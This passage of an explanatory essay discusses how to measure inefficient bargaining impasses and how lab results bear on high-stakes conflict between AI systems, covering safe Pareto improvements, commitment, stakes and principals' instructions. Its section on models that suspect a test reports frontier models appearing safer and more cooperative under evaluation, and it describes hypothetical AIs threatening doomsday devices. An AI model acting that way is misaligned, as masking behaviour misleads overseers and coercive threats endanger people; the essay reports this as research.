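|---|---|---|
| **An acceptable deal existed** | Good deal, if both sides did better than without one | Inefficient impasse |
| **No acceptable deal existed** | Bad deal for at least one side | Warranted no-deal |

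The inefficient impasse rate is the share of negotiations that end without a deal, among those where an acceptable deal existed. Suppose 400 of 1,000 negotiations end without a deal, and in 300 of those 400 no acceptable deal existed. If an acceptable deal existed in all of the other 700 negotiations, then 100 of those 700 ended in an inefficient impasse, a rate of 14%, compared with a raw no-deal rate of 40%. The earlier formula for the impasse rate applies only to those 700 negotiations.

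The evaluator can then compare this rate with the lowest rate possible when each side has private information. In the sealed-offer game, 44% of the meetings with a possible gain must fail, so a rate of 50% would leave little room for improvement. If both sides knew each other's limits, the same 50% would be entirely avoidable, like the disagreements between Roth's players when both knew both prizes. This comparison works only for a large set of negotiations, because the evaluator cannot identify any single impasse as unavoidable.

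For avoidable impasses, the evaluator looks for the step at which the talks failed. If nobody proposed an acceptable deal, as in Ali's games, the evaluator examines the proposals. If one side proposed an acceptable deal and the other refused it, the evaluator examines the refusal. Timeouts and unreadable messages are separate problems that more flexible demands might not solve.

This requires the following data:

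- each side's limit and what it gets without a deal, fixed before the talks begin
- the full range of possible deals and their value to each side
- what each side knew about the other, including the probabilities it had reason to assume
- the opening demands and every later offer and response
- the reason the talks ended, such as a refusal, a timeout or an error
- the final payoffs, which also reveal low demands that left part of the pie unclaimed

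A company that gives its agent a written price limit already has part of this record. But it has good reason to hide that limit from the other side, so a third party would have to collect the limits from both companies.

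## From laboratory impasse rates to high-stakes conflict between AI systems

In most of the experiments so far, two sides that reached an impasse lost little more than the deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk is concerned with disputes in which they could lose far more. Two powerful AI systems might bargain over resources, or over the values of a system they are building together, with war as the alternative to a deal. Nobody can test such disputes experimentally, so any estimate of how often these systems would clash has to rest on theory and results from disputes with much lower stakes.

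### Commitments first, demands second

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) describes two AI agents that bargain over a resource in two phases. In the first phase, each can make credible commitments about how it will bargain later, such as never to accept less than 50%. This phase ends when each agent knows exactly which bargaining procedure the other has committed to. In the second phase, the agents report their demands and what each will do if they fail to agree. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource. If the demands are incompatible, for example because one agent has locked in a demand for 50% and the other for 70%, each carries out its plan for disagreement, which may be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict.

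In the one-shot token game, a player names a number. Here each agent chooses a program, which receives information about the other's program before setting a demand. For example, A's program might demand everything if it can prove that B's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it might accept no less than 50% and fight over any disagreement.

Agents also control what they learn. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet credibly commit to it. Meanwhile, B might commit to a high demand, hoping that A will see this and yield. A can remove that incentive by not learning about B's commitments until it can make its own. The risk is that B does the same. An agent can also hand its remaining decisions to a successor it designed to bargain in a particular way, or wait until it has developed better ways to commit.

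The model simplifies reality in other ways. Every commitment is fully credible, neither side has private information, only two agents meet at a time, and human developers' choices play no part. But DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents commit simultaneously or reach a Nash equilibrium.

### Why capable agents might still clash

If agents can make their demands depend on each other's programs, it isn't obvious why they would ever clash. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni considers several ways one agent, B, could try to avoid a clash with another, A. B could look at A's program first and then choose a compatible demand. But A can foresee this and demand more from any agent that looks, since such an agent probably intends to adapt.

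Suppose B expects A to demand 70 of 100 tokens if B looks, which leaves B with 30. If B instead commits to 50 without looking, suppose it gets 50 when A's demand is compatible and nothing otherwise. Committing without looking gives B more on average if B puts the chance of compatible demands above 60%. At 70%, B averages 35 tokens, and three in ten encounters end in conflict.

A program that lowers its demand after a clash has the same weakness, because A can demand more from an opponent that will back down. The agents might still avoid a clash if they reasoned so similarly that each could treat its own choice as a guide to the other's. DiGiovanni doubts that all capable agents will be that similar. Two agents may accept the same theory of rational choice and still differ in how they model the dispute or which evidence they notice.

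This is also why DiGiovanni rejects Nash equilibrium as a prediction. In an equilibrium, each agent's program is the best reply to the other's actual program, yet each agent may have a reason not to find out what that program is. The argument shows how capable agents could clash, but not how often they would, because the result depends on beliefs that the model does not specify.

### Changing how the agents fight

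As a remedy, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. According to its *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2016. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something otherwise unimportant, so that opponents threaten that instead of what it originally valued.

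DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a superintelligent successor. A plans to demand a 50% share no matter what. B plans to demand 80% and to set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Under the safe Pareto improvement, both keep these demands, but each adds a clause that applies only if the other's program has such a clause too. If the demands clash, both propose to fight for control without doomsday devices, and they do so if their proposals match.

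The demands still add up to 130%, so the incompatibility rate is unchanged and the agents still fight, but the fight does less damage. An evaluator who measured only incompatible demands would conclude that the remedy had no effect. The remedy's advantage is that the agents don't have to agree on a fair division, which Stastny and colleagues' agents often failed to do.

### Objections to the remedy

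An agent that expects a milder conflict may demand more. The earlier game with demands of 60 or 40 shows how serious this could be. Let each side lose L tokens when both ask for 60. In the randomised equilibrium, each asks for 60 with probability 20/(60 + L):

| Loss to each side in a clash (L) | Chance that a side asks for 60 | Incompatibility rate | Average for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 11% | 40 |
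| 100 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.04% | 40 |

If an agreement cut the loss from 1,000 tokens to 100, both sides would demand more. Clashes would then become about 44 times as common, leaving neither side better off.

DiGiovanni answers that an agent should take part only if doing so doesn't lead the other side to demand more. It is still unclear how to define this condition. One version compares the other side's demand with what it would have been if the agent had refused to take part. A stricter version uses what the other side would have demanded if it had known about the refusal beforehand. If the other side would demand 60% whether or not the agent takes part, but only 50% if it knew beforehand that the agent would refuse, only the weaker version is satisfied.

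A counterpart may also refuse to take part and bargain harder against agents that do, or the two sides may insist on different improvements, which recreates the original dispute. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises a partial solution that DiGiovanni and colleagues published in 2024. They constructed strategies that sufficiently transparent agents plausibly have their own reasons to adopt, and that guarantee each side an outcome at least as good as its least preferred trade. But the result assumes that the agents commit independently, hold certain beliefs about those who refuse, and can each verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs.

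A more basic objection is that AI systems capable of such conflicts would discover these arrangements themselves. DiGiovanni thinks they probably would, but worries that earlier systems or their developers could rule the arrangements out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

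The research agenda therefore proposes to test current models for such mistakes. The tests would check whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, and whether they can tell if an arrangement is a safe Pareto improvement. They would begin with chats and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports brief initial results and a benchmark under construction, and says a staff shortage has limited progress. These tests are designed to detect clear reasoning errors, so they will not produce a clash rate either. DiGiovanni also says it is unclear how well evidence from current systems will transfer to future ones.

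### Larger stakes

In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change what the agents choose. The clash rate in the table above depends on the size of the loss relative to the pie. A larger loss makes clashes rarer, but this result requires the agents to have accurate beliefs about each other's demands. With a loss of 1,000 tokens, asking for 60 is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side does the same is below 1.9%. Two agents that both put this chance at 1% will both ask for 60 and clash every time.

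Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tested larger stakes with 288 students. Each student chose A or B once, and a pair earned money only if both chose the same letter. In one version, both letters paid both players the same. In the other, each player earned 20% more from a different letter. The published choices show how often both players would hold out for their own favourite:

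| Basic payoff | Players match, equal payoffs | Players match, different favourites | Both hold out, different favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 75% | 50% | 21% |
| £5 | 72% | 50% | 21% |
| £15 | 96% | 50% | 29% |

Higher stakes helped people coordinate when they wanted the same thing, but not when their interests conflicted. The rise from 21% to 29% could easily be due to chance, since it reflects 26 of 48 players holding out instead of 22. So the results show no sign that people become more accommodating as the stakes rise, at least up to £18.

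Players who failed to agree in this experiment only missed out on a gain, whereas a war brings losses. In *Coordination and focality under gain-loss framing*, Poulsen and Saral (2018) found that people coordinated on a focal point less often when payoffs were presented as losses, and that the effect was strongest at high stakes. This suggests that coordination would fail more often in high-stakes disputes, though some of those failures may come from both sides giving way.

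It is unknown whether higher stakes make language models more or less cooperative. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves, multiplying the penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate varied between 27% and 91%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's between 37% and 45%. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok became more cooperative as the penalties grew, while Qwen3 became slightly less so.

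The largest changes came at the low end, where some penalties were fractions. Between factors of 1 and 1,000, the models showed no common pattern. They may have been responding to how the numbers were written, since no model actually gained or lost anything. Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is also only loosely related to how much an agent demands.

### Described catastrophes

Cobben and colleagues' benchmark, GT-HarmBench, replaces tokens with stories about disasters. In one scenario, a defence minister must choose between limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks and fitted each to one of six simple games. On average, 15 models reached the socially best outcome with their copies in 61% of scenarios. The rate was 62% for the six models that Cobben and colleagues also used to test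 remedies. (The 63% given earlier comes from their comparison of self-play with cross-play.)

The remaining 39% includes failures other than incompatible demands. Nearly a third of the scenarios are Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which failure means that at least one side defects. Chicken is closer to a demand game, and both sides held out in only 6% of Chicken cases among the six models. In Battle of the Sexes, pairs failed to match in 53% of cases, but that figure includes pairs in which both sides gave way.

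There is some evidence that models are more careful when a scenario describes a catastrophe. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the best outcome in 8% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas but in 87% of the Chicken scenarios. Cobben and colleagues suggest that the catastrophic payoffs of a clash in Chicken deter aggression. But the incentives also differ, since giving way to an aggressive opponent is the best reply in Chicken but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

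Comparing different presentations of the same game is more informative. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, models reached the best outcome 10.6 percentage points less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. When given only the payoffs, models defected in about 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Token games without a story may therefore overstate how aggressively a model would act in a dispute with vividly described consequences. Vivid descriptions probably lower the rate of incompatible demands, but nobody has tested this in a demand game.

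### Models that suspect a test

A model that knows it is being tested may act differently than it would in a real dispute. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) reports that frontier models can distinguish tests from real use very reliably, and that some present themselves as safer and more cooperative than they are. If they do the same in bargaining tests, the true rate of incompatible demands is higher than the measured one.

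Cobben and colleagues looked for this problem in the written reasoning of ten models. Another model judged whether the models had recognised the test and changed their behaviour because of it, and flagged 0.34% of cases on average. But this check can't detect recognition that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

More realistic tests may help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company. When the set-up was realistic enough, they did little better than chance at telling the test from real use. The study was about sabotage, so it doesn't show how awareness of being tested affects demands.

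The direction is uncertain, too. Pan cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*. A model that thinks an evaluator is grading its negotiating skill might also demand more than it otherwise would.

### Instructions from principals

In a serious dispute, each agent would act for a government, a company or another AI system, and its instructions might matter more than its own tendencies. If both sides forbid their agents to accept less than 60% of the total, the demands will always be incompatible, whichever models they use. Such minimums can only raise an agent's demands or leave them unchanged.

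The effects of vaguer instructions are harder to predict. Han and colleagues told some agents that they were cooperative and others that they were selfish. When at least some penalties were larger than 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 21 percentage points more often when told it was cooperative, but Qwen3 cooperated 68 points less often. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more under the "selfish" instruction. The researchers could not explain this result. In two of the five languages, the prompt described penalties but told the models to maximise their reward. Araujo and Uhlig's Llama model demanded far more when it advised a person than when it played for itself, which is more direct evidence that acting for a principal can raise demands.

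### The ability to commit

Unlike most laboratory agents, DiGiovanni's agents can make binding commitments. In an example from the *Research Agenda*, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% before either can verify the other's commitment, much like the two sides in Schelling's example of crossed letters.

GT-HarmBench also gives reason for caution about agreements. In its Chicken scenarios, the share of cases in which both sides held out rose from 6% with no added mechanism to 26% when the prompt described an exchange of messages and 38% when it described a contract. Models that read that the other side would give way often held out themselves. These arrangements were only described in the prompt, so the result shows how models react to an expected concession, not what an enforced contract would do.

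Other mechanisms worked much better. A trusted mediator that recommended an action to each side raised the rate of socially best outcomes across all six games by 31 percentage points. *CoopEval* (2026) simulated more than 50,000 interactions among six models in social dilemmas and found that binding contracts and mediators recovered most of the possible collective benefit.

The ability to commit is therefore likely to raise the rate of incompatible demands when each side can bind itself alone, and to lower it when a commitment takes effect only after both sides have accepted the same deal. The evidence for the first claim is mostly theoretical, and the students in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment used their binding commitments to settle on equal splits. None of the language models in these tests could build a successor or inspect its opponent's program, so the ability to commit is where laboratory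 conditions differ most from the conflicts that concern the Center.

### Rates or only comparisons

It is reasonable to take the rates themselves seriously because developers may well build high-stakes negotiators from the same general-purpose models that researchers test, and because some results are quite stable. When Cobben and colleagues repeated a sample of their scenarios five times, the average changed by only 1.6 percentage points. Parravano and Poulsen's players matched half the time across a thirtyfold range of stakes. Shah and colleagues found that their models settled at extreme prices whatever their bargaining position. DiGiovanni allows that if people and current AIs find the same crude strategies intuitive, future AIs may do so too, but is unsure how strong this evidence is.

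Even a rough rate can also refute the claim that understanding a clash would be disastrous is enough to prevent one. Both sides held out in 6% of the Chicken scenarios, although the text described a catastrophe.

However, the level of a rate depends on test design choices that don't correspond to anything in the real world. GT-HarmBench's 61% depends on how many scenarios of each kind passed its filters. If all six games counted equally, the same results would average 68%, and nobody knows what mix of games future AI systems will face. Affonso's results also differed between model generations. DiGiovanni argues that even a long record of one agent's past bargaining would be a poor guide, because the agent made those decisions with beliefs it has since revised, and perhaps when much less was at stake and institutions could restrain both sides.

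On this view, laboratory experiments can show that one condition produces more clashes than another, but not how many clashes to expect elsewhere. This is the safer reading, provided that researchers repeat each comparison with several models. Han and colleagues compared how each pair of models responded to larger payoffs, and in six of the ten pairs the responses were negatively correlated, so a comparison that held for one model would often have been misleading for another.

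Even if a laboratory comparison carries over to real disputes, the size of the effect may remain uncertain. In the Chicken scenarios, a described contract raised the clash rate from 6% to 38%, an increase of 32 percentage points, or roughly sixfold. If the rate in a real dispute were 0.1% without a contract, adding 32 points would make it about 32%, while multiplying it by six would make it about 0.6%. We cannot determine from the experiment which calculation to use.
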